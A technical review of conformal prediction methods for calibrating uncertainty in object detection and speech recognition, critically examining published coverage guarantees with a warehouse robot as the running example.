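Published coverage figures are easy to misread because an error level of 0.1 can apply to a side, a box or an image. Ries and colleagues set α = 0.1 for each of a box's four coordinates, which guarantees only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60% coverage for whole boxes. Across their experiments at this level, whole-box coverage was between 69% and 77%, comfortably above the 60% guarantee but far below what a 90% target would require.

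*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes guarantees about objects from guarantees about images. A 90% guarantee about objects allows one person in ten to stick out of the corrected box, while a 90% guarantee about images can require every person to be inside a box in nine images out of ten. The difference grows with the number of people in the image. A robot planning a path through a group of five workers needs boxes that cover all five, but if each worker is covered independently with probability 0.9, this happens in only 59% of such frames.

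A milder image-level loss is the share of people in an image who are not covered, which the engineers then average over images. This average gives each image equal weight, however many people it shows. If nine images each show one covered worker and a tenth shows eleven uncovered workers, the average loss is 10%, although 11 of the 20 workers (55%) are not covered.

The choice also changes what the proof assumes. Object-level calibration treats each person as a separate exchangeable example, but people in the same picture share the lighting, the camera angle and often a rack that hides their legs. Successive video frames have even more in common. Image-level calibration allows any dependence between people in the same image, but it leaves a smaller sample, since 1,000 boxes from 200 images count as 200 examples.

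### People without a box

The proof for matched boxes applies only to pairs of a true box and a detected box. A person the detector misses has no detected box, so no margin applies to them. If the detector finds 95% of people and the margins cover 90% of those, 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all people are inside a corrected box. That leaves out 145 of every 1,000 people, even though the system meets its 90% guarantee. Mahin and colleagues measured a recall of 0.36 for YOLO11m at night. At that recall, about 32% of people would be inside a corrected box, even if the margins worked as well at night as by day.

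The matching rule can hide further failures. Andéol and colleagues note that early work on conformal detection calibrated only on pairs whose IoU exceeded some threshold. The detected box that was 40 pixels off had an IoU of one third, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude its score from calibration and make the margins smaller. The guarantee therefore holds only for detections that exceed the threshold, and the robot can't identify these during operation because computing the IoU requires the true box.

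Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2026), in *TriCCOT*, provide an example from satellite images. Their system proposes boxes, enlarges them with the α/4 method at α = 0.15, and passes the enlarged crops to a classifier. They state that, under the usual assumptions, a fraction 1−α of the true objects lie entirely within the adjusted boxes, but their proof supports this only for objects that received a box. They report no measured coverage. The complete system's recall on their main dataset was 53.79%, far below 85% of all objects, though the classifier probably caused some of the misses and the box finder alone may have done better. Enlarging the boxes did improve detection accuracy. Without it, mean average precision, a standard measure of that accuracy, fell from 76.5% to 69.1%, because tight crops left the classifier with too little context. The enlargement also adds little processing time,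 taking 2.4 of the system's 35.5 milliseconds per image on an embedded board.

Engineers can include missed people in the calibration by giving each of them an infinite score. If the detector misses 50 of the 1,000 people in the calibration set, only 950 scores on each side are finite. The α/4 method uses the 976th smallest score on each side, which is infinite, so the corrected box would have to fill the whole image. With one score per box, engineers use the 901st smallest, which is still finite. The resulting margin covers about 95% of the detected people, or about 90% of all 1,000. If the detector misses more than a tenth of the people, no finite margin can reach 90%, and the engineers have to lower the confidence threshold so that the detector keeps more boxes.

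### Calibrating threshold, position and class in turn

Andéol and colleagues include the confidence threshold in the calibration. Their method, sequential conformal risk control, extends conformal risk control from one setting to three:

- **Confidence.** The threshold drops until the average of a chosen loss is below a limit. One such loss is 1 if an image has fewer boxes than true objects and 0 otherwise. A milder version is the shortfall as a share of the true objects.
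- **Position.** A rule matches every true object with its nearest remaining box, and all boxes grow until the average share of objects not fully inside their matched box is below a second limit.
- **Class.** Each box receives every class whose probability exceeds a calibrated level, and the average share of objects whose true class is absent from the set must stay below a third limit.

The threshold comes first because it determines which boxes are left to enlarge and label. The other two settings don't affect each other and can be computed in parallel.

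Applying conformal risk control three times in a row on the same calibration images would invalidate its proof. The proof requires a setting that treats the calibration images and the new image alike, but here the margin depends on a threshold computed from the calibration images only. Fresh calibration images for each step would solve this but require more labelling. Andéol and colleagues instead compute two thresholds from the same images. An ideal threshold would be computed from all n+1 images, including the new one, and would treat them all alike. The loss on the new image is unknown, but it lies between zero and its maximum B. Assuming B gives a threshold that keeps at least as many boxes as the ideal one, and the robot uses this threshold in operation. Assuming zero gives a threshold that keeps no more boxes than the ideal one, and the engineers use it only to calibrate the margins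 and class sets. Margins calibrated with fewer boxes are at least as wide as the ideal margins, so neither substitution weakens the guarantee.

For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an expected position loss of at most α_loc and an expected class loss of at most α_cls, provided that both limits are at least α_cnf + 1/(n+1), where α_cnf is the limit for the confidence step. The larger of the two losses in each image has an expected value of at most α_loc + α_cls. The engineers must fix all the limits before looking at the calibration data.

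The argument assumes that an extra box never increases the loss, which is not quite true. A lower threshold may admit a low-confidence box that the matching rule prefers but that cuts off the worker's legs. Andéol and colleagues fix this as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for non-monotonic losses, by using an upper bound on the loss that cannot rise as the threshold falls. To keep this bound from inflating the margins, they first discard boxes with a confidence below 0.001. The theorem also requires the position and class losses to be zero at the most cautious setting, so the detector must return at least one box for every image that contains an object. If it returns none for a lone worker in an aisle, the condition is violated because there is no box to enlarge.

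In every other case the method counts missed people. If the detector draws no box for a worker, the method matches him to the nearest box drawn for something else, and he counts as covered only if the margin extends that box over him. If the box belongs to a pallet, the class loss records an error unless the pallet's class set includes "person".

### Results on everyday photographs

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO with two detectors, DETR and YOLOv8. They split the 5,000 validation images in half, for calibration and testing, so both sets came from the same distribution. They concede that using validation images may break the method's assumptions, because the detectors' developers could have used those images to select their models. With limits of 0.02 for confidence and 0.05 each for position and class, the measured losses stayed within the limits except in a few runs, where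 they were slightly higher.

The size of the output depended heavily on the rule for matching true objects with boxes. This table shows the results for DETR at the combined limit of 0.1, with the best choice of losses for each rule:

| Rule for the nearest box | Growth in box side length | Classes per box (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed to cover the object | 1.06× | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the true class | 15.2× | 1.0 |
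| Mixture of the two | 1.40× | 8.7 |
| Generalised IoU (a variant of IoU) | 29.1× | 46.8 |

Matching by position finds a box close to the object but often one with the wrong class, so the class sets must grow to include half of all the classes. Matching by class keeps these sets small but requires larger boxes. In this experiment, no single rule gave both small boxes and small class sets. The mixture is probably the only usable choice for a robot, but a set of nearly nine classes still leaves it unclear to a planner whether the object is a person. At a combined limit of 0.2, the mixture did much better, with boxes only 4% larger and an average of 0.9 classes per set, so some sets were empty.

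The smallest growth factors also come with the weakest guarantee about position. The best factor was 1.58 when the box had to contain each object completely, but 1.06 was possible when the loss was the average share of an object's area outside the box. A worker's outstretched arm outside the box adds very little to that loss. Andéol and colleagues recommend the area-based loss in general but accept that some critical applications need full containment, and keeping clear of people is surely one of them.

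The guarantee held with both detectors, but its usefulness differed. At the combined limit of 0.2, YOLOv8 kept fewer boxes per image than DETR (15 versus 24 with the strict counting loss), but its boxes had to grow by a factor of 3.9 for full containment, compared with 1.3 for DETR. A box four times as wide and tall as the worker would often block an entire aisle.

### What the image-level guarantee omits

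The method does not penalise false alarms. In one test image, the output had good boxes around two zebras and a third, unpenalised box around the pair, which matched no labelled object. The method cannot control precision, because precision rises and falls too irregularly with the threshold. A robot calibrated this way may therefore stop for many people who aren't there. This is a practical concern, since the strictest setting in the experiment produced about 26 boxes per image.

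The loss for the confidence step counts predicted boxes regardless of their position. If an image shows three workers, three predicted boxes around pallets give zero loss. Only the position and class steps can reveal the error.

Andéol and colleagues assign a loss of zero to any image without true objects, which lowers the average loss. This is sensible for photographs that nearly all show something, but a warehouse camera mostly records empty aisles. If 80% of the frames contain no one, an average position loss of 0.05 across all frames allows an average of 0.25 in the frames with people. Calibrating only on frames with at least one person avoids this, and the guarantee then applies to such frames.

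The average includes all 80 classes, so it can hide poor results for people, just as average coverage could hide failures on "stop". The warehouse robot's engineers should compute the losses for people separately.

### Margins that depend on the class

People, pallets and forklifts differ in shape, and a detector's errors on them differ too. Calibrating the margins separately for each class takes account of this, but the robot doesn't know the true class of what it sees. Timans and colleagues devised a two-step method for this problem, which Ries and colleagues adopt and extend:

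1. Compute a conformal set of classes for the detected object.
2. Enlarge the box by the largest margin that belongs to any class in the set.

Suppose the calibrated margins are 8 pixels for a pallet, 12 for a person and 30 for a forklift. A box with the set {person, pallet} grows by 12 pixels, and one with {person, forklift} by 30. If the set contains the true class, the margin is at least as wide as that class requires, so the class-specific guarantee still holds. An empty set would leave the box without a margin, so Ries and colleagues always include at least the most likely class.

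Timans and colleagues assume that class and position errors are independent. If each step is calibrated class by class, with error levels α_class and α_box, this gives joint coverage of at least (1−α_class)(1−α_box). Ries and colleagues consider independence unlikely, since distance and occlusion make both tasks harder, but show that the bound also holds if success at the two tasks tends to occur together. Assuming independence raises the bound only slightly. With α_class = 0.01 and α_box = 0.1, the product is 89.1%, while subtracting both error levels from 1 gives 89% without any assumption about dependence.

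The experiment used KITTI, a collection of street scenes on which the detector's classifier is more than 99% accurate. Ries and colleagues built the class sets with RAPS, which produced 1.8 classes per box, rather than with a simpler method that produced 3.5, because every unnecessary class can widen the box. With α = 0.1 per coordinate, coverage rose from 75% with a single set of margins for all classes to 77% with the two-step method, while the average IoU between the corrected and the true box fell from 0.75 to 0.68. They left out their two other datasets because the classifier was less certain there and the boxes would have become too large. The method therefore works best when the classifier is nearly certain of the class. It does nothing for missed objects, and a rare class may have too few calibration boxes for stable margins.

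### Runways and conformal average precision

Cutting off part of a runway is a serious error in an automatic landing system, because the next stage works on the cropped image, which must include the runway's corners. Zouzou and colleagues fine-tuned two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on synthetic images of landing approaches. They then calibrated margins for enlarging the predicted boxes, with α = 0.3, a coverage target of only 70%. Measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%. The average margins were 7 to 12 pixels, and the sides of the boxes grew by 11% to 16%. Additive margins gave slightly higher coverage than multiplicative ones for both detectors.

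The usual accuracy measure hides the problem that the margins solve. Average precision summarises a detector's precision over all levels of recall, and its mean over classes is called mAP. Both judge a box's position by its IoU, so a box that cuts off a corner can pass. Zouzou and colleagues therefore propose conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), which also requires the box to contain the whole object. The effect is drastic:

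| Detector | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, uncorrected | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, additive margins | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative margins | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, uncorrected | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, additive margins | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative margins | 96.7% | 52.7% |

Even a well-trained detector can score near zero because it places each edge of a box sometimes slightly too far out and sometimes slightly too far in. If each happened half the time, independently for the four edges, only one box in sixteen would contain its object. C-mAP also drops when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms, which the coverage of matched boxes doesn't measure. But C-mAP is measured on one test set and provides no guarantee about the next image.

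The test images for the coverage experiment were 20% of a pool that mixed real and synthetic pictures. Zouzou and colleagues don't say where the calibration images came from, but they probably came from the rest of the pool. If so, the experiment tested the detectors on real pictures after training on synthetic ones, but it didn't test the margins on images that differed from the calibration set. The task was also easier than detection in a warehouse, because every image has exactly one labelled runway, which makes matching trivial, and the detectors found nearly all the runways.

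### Margins that depend on the image

A fixed margin is too wide for a worker in plain view and too narrow for one half hidden behind a rack. Dividing each error by σ(x), an estimate of its expected size for input x, corrects this. The score is then |error| / σ(x), and the margin used in operation is q × σ(x), where q is the calibrated threshold. The coverage guarantee still holds as long as σ isn't fitted to the calibration data.

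Ries and colleagues take σ from the detector itself. During training, the network learns to output a variance for each coordinate along with the coordinate, so the robot needs no second model and no repeated runs. They compared fixed with scaled margins at α = 0.1 per coordinate on three collections of driving scenes, averaging over 100 random splits into 80% calibration and 20% test data:

| Test scenes | Detector trained on | Coverage, fixed / scaled | IoU, fixed / scaled |
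|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 75% / 72% | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| BDD | BDD | 74% / 72% | 0.43 / 0.46 |
| CODA | BDD | 72% / 70% | 0.45 / 0.51 |

Ries and colleagues conclude that scaling gives tighter boxes without sacrificing coverage. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed 60% but fell by two or three points in every row, so some of the improvement in this table may come from smaller boxes. Their two-step experiment on KITTI with α = 0.05 is a fairer comparison, because both versions covered 88% of boxes. Scaling still raised the IoU there, from 0.59 with fixed margins to 0.70.

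Ries and colleagues present CODA, a dataset of unusual road situations, as a test under distribution shift. The shift affects only the detector, which was trained on BDD. The boxes used to calibrate and test the margins all came from CODA, and coverage held as the theorem predicts. Calibrating on BDD and testing on CODA would show how well the margins hold in a new environment.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, train a separate small network to estimate the errors. The network takes 13 numbers per box, including the coordinates, confidence score, area and distance from the image centre, and outputs four interval widths. Training rewards narrow intervals and penalises deviations from the target coverage. A calibration step then multiplies all widths by a common factor.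 On a small Intel computer that a mobile robot could carry, this reduced the average interval from 102 to 51 pixels at 90% coverage, so the true edge may be about 25 pixels to either side of the detected one. The extra computation took about 3.5 milliseconds per frame, during which the warehouse robot would move 5 millimetres.

On standard datasets, the intervals shrank by 46% to 54%. Coverage with the same detector was 90.2% on COCO, 89.6% on BDD100K and 88.7% on Cityscapes, the last two slightly below target. Kumar and colleagues also describe replacing the exact threshold with a weighted average of five neighbouring scores, most of them below the required rank. The proof then no longer holds exactly, although the difference should be small with thousands of examples. They do not say how they selected the calibration data for the detection experiments, so their results are not evidence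 that the margins would hold in an unfamiliar place.

For a robot among people, the distribution of errors matters more than the average. Coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones. Kumar and colleagues deliberately set a lower training target for large objects, 85% rather than 90%, and defined them as objects larger in area than a 96-pixel square. The worker in the 80 × 200 pixel box counts as large. People look larger in the image when they are close, so a robot with these targets would give the least reliable boxes to the people it is most likely to hit, even with average coverage near 90%. Reversing the targets or calibrating nearby people separately would fix this, but the boxes around them would be wider.

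Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever a user describes in words, such as "person in a yellow vest", instead of a fixed list of classes. Their confidence scores and boxes depend on the wording, so a threshold calibrated with the prompt "person" carries no guarantee for the prompt "worker". There is also no complete list of classes from which to build a prediction set. Engineers can still fix the prompts before calibration and treat the result as an ordinary detector, but the guarantee does not cover new descriptions that an operator types while the robot is running.

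## Guarantees for speech recognition: transcripts, words and commands

A program can score every command in a list of twelve, but not every sentence that a full speech recogniser could output. Conformal methods for speech therefore start from the list of hypotheses that beam search produces. They can return part of the list or mark the words on which its transcripts disagree. If a robot accepts only a fixed set of commands, they can also turn the list into a small set of possible commands.

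### A set of transcripts with a good one in it

Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification*, adapted conformal risk control to transcripts. The team, mostly from Airbus, had air traffic control in mind but used 2,620 audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. Their recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, scores 30 letters and other symbols for every 20 milliseconds of audio. They changed its beam search to return every surviving candidate transcript with its score, which gave an average of 102 candidates per recording in a fast setting and 312 in a slow one.

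Their first algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep the best k candidates (50, 150 or 300) and convert their scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. Go down the list, adding up the weights, and stop when the sum reaches a setting λ. The candidates passed so far form the prediction set.
3. Assign a loss of 1 if every transcript in the set has a WER of 2% or more, and a loss of 0 otherwise.
4. Use conformal risk control on the calibration recordings to find the smallest λ that keeps the average loss within the limit.

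If the transcripts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and so on, a λ of 0.75 returns two transcripts and a λ of 0.85 returns three. Raising λ can only add transcripts, so it never increases the loss, as the theorem requires.

Ernez and colleagues set α to 0.2 and lowered it slightly in the calculation to protect against an unlucky calibration set, accepting a 10% chance of one. Over 100 random splits in the slow setting, the set contained a transcript with a WER below 2% for 82.4% to 82.7% of recordings, depending on k. These sets held 29 to 31 transcripts on average. Coverage was about the same in the fast setting, but the sets averaged 36 to 44 transcripts.

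The abstract shortens this to a guarantee that the WER is below 2% with 80% confidence and an average set of 29 sentences, which is easy to misread. The guarantee applies only to the best transcript in the set, not to the recogniser's top-ranked transcript or to all 29, and the output doesn't show which one is best. The top-ranked transcript, which a robot would normally act on, was exactly right for only 61.6% of the recordings.

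The 2% target also requires a perfect transcript for any recording of 50 words or fewer, because a single wrong word gives a WER of at least 2%. The recordings averaged about 20 words, so for most of them the guarantee concerns a word-perfect transcript. For a five-word command, any target up to 20% would require the same.

### The ceiling set by the hypothesis list

For 15.2% of the recordings, none of the best 300 candidates in the slow setting met the target, so no choice of λ can raise coverage above 84.8%. Protection against unlucky calibration sets adds a margin of √(ln 10 / 2,620), or 3 percentage points, with 1,310 calibration recordings, half of the collection. To promise 80%, the calibration therefore has to aim for 83%, less than two points below the maximum. This is why Ernez and colleagues promised 80% and not the more usual 90%.

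The slow setting produced three times as many candidates as the fast one, but the share of recordings with an exactly correct candidate rose only from 82.2% to 84.0%. Beam search probably fills much of the candidate list with small variations on the same mistake.

The ceiling also weakens the theorem, which requires the loss to be at most α at the most cautious setting. A recording with no good candidate violates this condition because its loss is 1 even with the complete list. Ernez and colleagues check only that such recordings make up less than a share α of their data. If the same is true of new recordings, the practical effect is small, but the result then depends on how good the recogniser is, which conformal methods are supposed to avoid. If good candidates were missing for 30% of shouts in a warehouse, no λ could deliver 80% coverage. A runtime monitor would need a separate response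 for that case, such as asking the speaker to repeat the command.

Long lists also take time to produce. In the slow setting, decoding a recording of 286 time steps took 19.2 seconds, although the recording lasts only 5.7 seconds at 20 milliseconds per step. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, because it describes 286 steps as longer than about 95% of the recordings, but the total of 4 hours and 20 minutes implies an average of 6 seconds each. Even if the recording was twice as long, decoding it took longer than speaking it. The fast setting took 2.1 seconds for the same recording and 0.54 seconds for one of 97 steps (about two seconds of speech). Only the fast setting could be useful to a robot, and even a 0.54-second delay is long when the command is a shouted "stop".

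Robot commands are short, which helps with transcription. Ernez and colleagues expected better transcripts for shorter recordings, so they also calibrated the shorter and longer halves of their data separately. They allowed an error level of 0.15 for the shorter half and 0.25 for the longer half, keeping the average at 0.2. Engineers who calibrate on recorded commands instead of audiobook sentences would get the same benefit without splitting their data by length.

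### Correcting a transcript with a language model

A system that only selects from the hypothesis list can't return a sentence that isn't on it, but a language model can read the candidates and write a new transcript. For example, it could combine two wrong candidates, "stock before the red line" and "stop before a red lane", into "stop before the red line". *HyPoradise* is a benchmark for this approach, with more than 316,000 pairs of hypothesis lists and correct transcripts.

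More candidates give the language model more evidence but also more errors to copy. *Confident and Adaptive Generative Speech Recognition via Risk Control* (Damri and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) chooses the number of candidates for each utterance and calibrates the choice with Learn Then Test. The details and figures below come from a Papernotes summary that appears to be machine-written, so they need checking against the original paper.

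The recogniser supplies five candidates. As in the first algorithm of Ernez and colleagues, the program converts their scores into weights and goes down the list until the sum reaches λ. It passes the selected candidates to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model trained for such corrections. The loss for one utterance is

loss = WER of the correction made from the selected candidates − lowest WER among the corrections made from the top 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 candidates

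Say a worker speaks five words, and the corrections made from the top one, two, three, four and five candidates have WERs of 40%, 20%, 0%, 20% and 20%, respectively. The loss is 20 percentage points if the program selects two candidates, zero if it selects three, and 20 points again if it selects four. Because adding candidates can increase the loss, ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply.

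If all five corrections read "stock before red line", the WER is 40% however many candidates the program selects, so the loss is zero. The method therefore limits only the accuracy that the system loses by choosing the wrong number of candidates. It doesn't limit the WER, so a robot could meet any such limit and still misunderstand every command.

Papernotes gives these results:

| Dataset | WER, top candidate | WER, correction from all five | WER, adaptive number | Average number of candidates | Limit on the loss |
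|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TedLium-3 (talks) | 9.30% | 7.53% | 7.52% | 2.5 | 2.3% |
| CHiME-4 (noisy speech) | 11.49% | 6.24% | 6.37% | 3.9 | 2.7% |
| CommonVoice (volunteers) | 12.44% | 8.32% | 8.51% | 3.3 | 1.9% |

Most of the improvement in WER comes from the language model. The adaptive step saves computation by giving the model 23% to 50% fewer candidates, with nearly the same accuracy. The loss stayed within its limit in 92% to 98% of trials, more often than guaranteed, although the guaranteed rate for CHiME-4 was only 75%. The limits are loose. On TedLium-3, the guarantee allows the WER to average 2.3 points above the best achievable result, which is more than the 1.8 points gained by correcting from all five candidates.

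Like a decoder restricted to a grammar, the language model can produce a command that nobody gave, and the loss gives this error the same weight as any other wrong word.

### Marking doubtful words

A list of 29 transcripts is hard to read, so Ernez and colleagues devised a second algorithm that returns only the top transcript and marks its doubtful words. It finds these words by comparing the top transcript with the other candidates. In the earlier example, the recogniser's first choice was "stock before red line", followed by "stop before the red line" and "stop before a red lane". "Before" and "red" appear in both alternatives and "line" appears in one, but "stock" appears in neither, which makes it suspect.

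For each word of the top transcript, the algorithm records this share, the shares of the neighbouring words, the word's length and position, and the length of the sentence. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, learns from 1,400 recordings to predict whether the word is correct. On separate test recordings, it identified only 44% of the wrong words. The conformal step then uses 500 further recordings with 9,343 words to turn the classifier's output into one of three answers: {correct}, {wrong} or {correct, wrong}, which means the word could be either.

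Only about 5.5% of the words were wrong, and this imbalance undermined the first version. The table shows the results at α = 0.1 in the slow setting, with and without the protection against an unlucky calibration set:

| Calibration | Protection | Coverage, all words | Coverage, wrong words | Coverage, correct words | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words together | no | 90% | 49% | 93% | 1.06 |
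| All words together | yes | 91% | 51% | 94% | 1.08 |
| Wrong and correct words separately | no | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.55 |
| Wrong and correct words separately | yes | 91% | 94% | 91% | 1.68 |

When calibrated on all words together, the algorithm met its 90% target but labeled about half of the wrong words {correct}. Class-conditional calibration raised coverage of the wrong words to 90%, but it also produced many more doubtful words. The average set size was 1.55, so at least 55% of all words were labeled {correct, wrong}.

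The paper's conclusion reports 90% coverage with only 10% of the words uncertain. That coverage is for words in general, and the 10% figure doesn't apply to the abstract's claim to detect 90% of badly transcribed words. In 1,000 words, about 55 are wrong. To catch 50 of them, the class-conditional version marks roughly 650 words as uncertain (if no set is empty), so only one marked word in thirteen is an error. Nearly every five-word command would contain at least one marked word. A robot that asked for a repeat each time would get little work done, though it could restrict the check to words that matter, such as "stop" or a bay number.

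The small number of errors also limits how strict the algorithm can be. The calibration data contained only 591 wrong words, so the protection is 4.4 percentage points, which explains the 94% in the last row. At α = 0.01, the protected version had no solution even when all 9,343 words were calibrated together, because the protection was 1.1 points and the error level only 1 point.

Deleted words are a more serious gap, because the algorithm can only mark words that appear in the transcript. The top transcript above also lacks "the", which is harmless. But if a worker shouts "don't move" and the recogniser drops "don't", only "move" is left to judge, and that word is correct. The object detector has a similar problem when it draws no box around a person.

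### Words from the same recording are not exchangeable

Words from one recording are related, as people in one picture are. They share a speaker and background noise, and an error on one word can lead to an error on the next. Errors therefore come in groups. Swapping words between recordings would break up these groups, so the individual words are not exchangeable, even if the recordings are.

The effect on average coverage is probably small here. Ernez and colleagues kept each recording whole when they split the data, and coverage averaged over 100 splits was 90%. With 500 calibration recordings, one unusual recording has little effect. If the engineers had taken the same number of words from ten long recordings, average coverage could be far off.

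The protection against an unlucky calibration set weakens more, because its formula assumes independent examples. The margin is 1.1 percentage points for 9,343 independent words and would be 4.8 points for 500 independent recordings with one word each. The correct margin for words grouped by recording lies between these values and depends on how strongly errors cluster, so 1.1 points is too small.

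Engineers can avoid the problem by treating each recording as a single example, as Wen and colleagues did with dialogues. The loss for a recording would be the share of its wrong words that the algorithm accepts as correct, and conformal risk control would limit the average of this loss. The sample would be smaller. The guarantee would also change, because each recording would count equally and a recording without errors would have a loss of zero, which lowers the average just as empty camera frames do.

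### Recogniser confidence scores as error detectors

Many recognisers already attach a confidence score to each word, so a simpler monitor could flag every word that scores below a threshold. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested this with nine recognisers, including Whisper and the services of Amazon and Google, on 90 three-minute English recordings. On average, words with higher scores were more often correct, but the scores were poor at detecting errors. Depending on the recogniser, between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught between 36% and 64% of the errors. For every 100 errors, Whisper's scores caught about 54 and raised about 58 false alarms.

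These figures are optimistic for two reasons. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, which requires knowing the true words. They also had to leave out 7,489 deleted words because these have no score. In operation, one threshold has to serve for all transcripts, and the best value ranged from an average of 0.55 for AssemblyAI's recogniser to 0.94 for Google's.

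High average confidence did not indicate accuracy either. Google's recogniser and Whisper both had an average confidence score of 0.94, but Google's WER was 24% and Whisper's was 8%. A monitor therefore could not rely on raw scores to compare the accuracy of different recognisers.

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 people to correct German transcripts while listening to the audio once. Participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% with a balanced threshold and 45% with a stricter one that highlighted more words. The differences were not statistically significant. Highlighting would probably help a factory operator watching a robot's transcript just as little.

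Conformal calibration can raise the error detection rate to any chosen level, but it can't improve the underlying score. The word marker of Ernez and colleagues had to flag well over half of all words to catch 90% of the errors because its classifier was so poor at separating correct words from incorrect ones. Calibrating a recogniser's built-in confidence scores is likely to involve a similar trade-off.

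Another approach is to train the recogniser to leave a gap where it would otherwise guess. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest version of Whisper on transcripts in which a placeholder replaced the model's mistakes, including words it had left out. A placeholder can therefore mark a missing word, which a word score cannot do. They then trained the model further with a reward that counts correct words and subtracts a penalty for errors. The penalty for a word hidden by a placeholder is about half that for a wrong word, a ratio they derived from 980 judgements by 42 listeners.

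On clean audiobooks, the reward score rose from 0.860 to 0.881, while a plain confidence threshold reached 0.865. On mixed English and Mandarin speech, it rose from −0.11 to 0.48, but part of that gain came from better recognition, since the share of correctly transcribed words also rose, from 59% to 74%. For the warehouse robot, a gap followed by "before the red line" is safer than "stock before the red line", because the robot can treat the gap as a reason to halt and ask. Without calibration, such a gap has no guaranteed error rate.

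### A prediction set of commands

For a robot, the command matters more than the exact transcript. If a worker says "take it to bay fourteen", the robot still goes to the right place if it transcribes this as "take it to the bay fourteen", but not if it transcribes it as "take it to bay four".

Misheard numbers and names are common when software acts on speech. *SpeechGym* (2026) compared voice agents on the same tasks in speech and in text. The agents got a value wrong, such as a digit in a postcode or a letter in a name, in 32% of the spoken runs and 2% of the text runs. In these cases they typically chose the right operation, so the rest of the plan looked sound. The agents handled database entries rather than machines, but a spoken command to a robot can contain the same sort of value, such as a bay number.

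To build a prediction set, the engineers map every transcript on the hypothesis list to a command and add up the weights for each command. Suppose the warehouse has 20 bays and the recogniser returns this list:

| Transcript | Weight | Command |
|---|---|---|
| take it to bay four | 0.45 | bay 4 |
| take it to bay fourteen | 0.30 | bay 14 |
| take it to bay forty | 0.12 | none |
| take it to the bay fourteen | 0.08 | bay 14 |
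| take it today for | 0.05 | none |

Bay 4 has a weight of 0.45, and bay 14 has a weight of 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the weight of the command. If calibration on recorded commands gives a threshold of 0.70, the set includes every command with a weight of at least 0.30, which makes it {bay 4, bay 14}. A robot acting on the top transcript would have driven to bay 4.

This removes the limit that Ernez and colleagues encountered. If no transcript on the list matches the true command, that command has a weight of zero and a score of 1. When this happens in more than a share α of the calibration recordings, the threshold becomes 1 and every set contains all the commands. The sets are then useless but still correct, and the engineers see at once that the recogniser isn't good enough.

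The guarantee assumes that the speaker gave one of the listed commands to this robot. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) names following a bystander and acting on ambiguous references as the main risks for robots that act on sound. For conversational agents, it lists acting on misheard content and acting before the speaker has made a correction. If a worker says "bay four, no, fourteen", the robot may already be on its way to bay four. Engineers can add "no command" as a possible answer and calibrate it on recorded conversations, but a remark to a colleague may contain exactly the words of a command, so even a perfect transcript can lead to the wrong action.

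If the set contains two bays, the robot should ask for clarification. The same recogniser processes the answer, so a yes-or-no question is better than "four or fourteen?", which risks the same confusion. If the first set omits the right bay for at most 5% of commands, and the robot misunderstands the follow-up answer for at most 2% of all commands, the pallet goes to the wrong bay for at most 7% of them. This guarantee holds because every command ends in a delivery. If the robot ignored unclear commands, the guarantee would no longer hold for the ones it carried out, because they would be a selected subset.

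KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a language model, works in a similar way. According to *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026), it uses conformal prediction to assess the planner's uncertainty and asks a person for help when that uncertainty is high. The same paper objects that robots can't detect some of their failures, such as a misunderstood instruction or a wrongly recognised object, and so don't know when to ask. If the speech system mishears a command as "Take it to bay four", the instruction is still clear, and nothing in the text would make the planner uncertain. The speech system therefore has to pass on the uncertainty in its hypothesis list.

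### Missing "stop" and hearing it falsely

Whether a robot should act on an uncertain command depends on the consequences of acting wrongly and of failing to act. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark for voice commands in cars, treats "False Execute" as the principal safety error. This error occurs when a language model authorises a command immediately but should have chosen another response. The benchmark assumes an accurate transcript, so it doesn't cover recognition errors. False execution is clearly the worse mistake when the command is to open a door or raise a fork. For "stop", missing the command is worse because someone could be injured, whereas a needless halt wastes a few seconds.

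If the recogniser's probabilities were reliable, the rule would be simple. Let p be the probability that the shout was "stop". Halting is then the better choice if

p > cost of a false halt / (cost of a false halt + cost of a missed "stop")

If missing a "stop" is 1,000 times as bad as halting unnecessarily, the robot should halt whenever the probability p that the speaker said "stop" exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. No recogniser's scores can be trusted at that level, because checking them would require thousands of utterances with scores near 0.001. Class-conditional calibration avoids this problem because engineers directly choose what share of "stop" commands the robot may miss.

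False halts still have to be measured. If the robot hears 500 other utterances a day and 3% of them produce a prediction set containing "stop", it halts needlessly 15 times. With five real "stops" a day, three in four halts would be false. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a threshold that produced 150 false halts a day would tempt the staff to turn the stop function off.

The calibration recordings also have to include every kind of failure that can occur before recognition begins. A speech system first has to detect that somebody is speaking. If it misses a shout, it produces no hypothesis list and no prediction set, and a coverage rate measured on recordings already trimmed to the speech doesn't include the failure. Engineers can play the shouts into the running system and give each missed one an infinite score. As with missed people, no finite threshold can then reach 99% coverage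 if the system misses more than 1% of the shouts.

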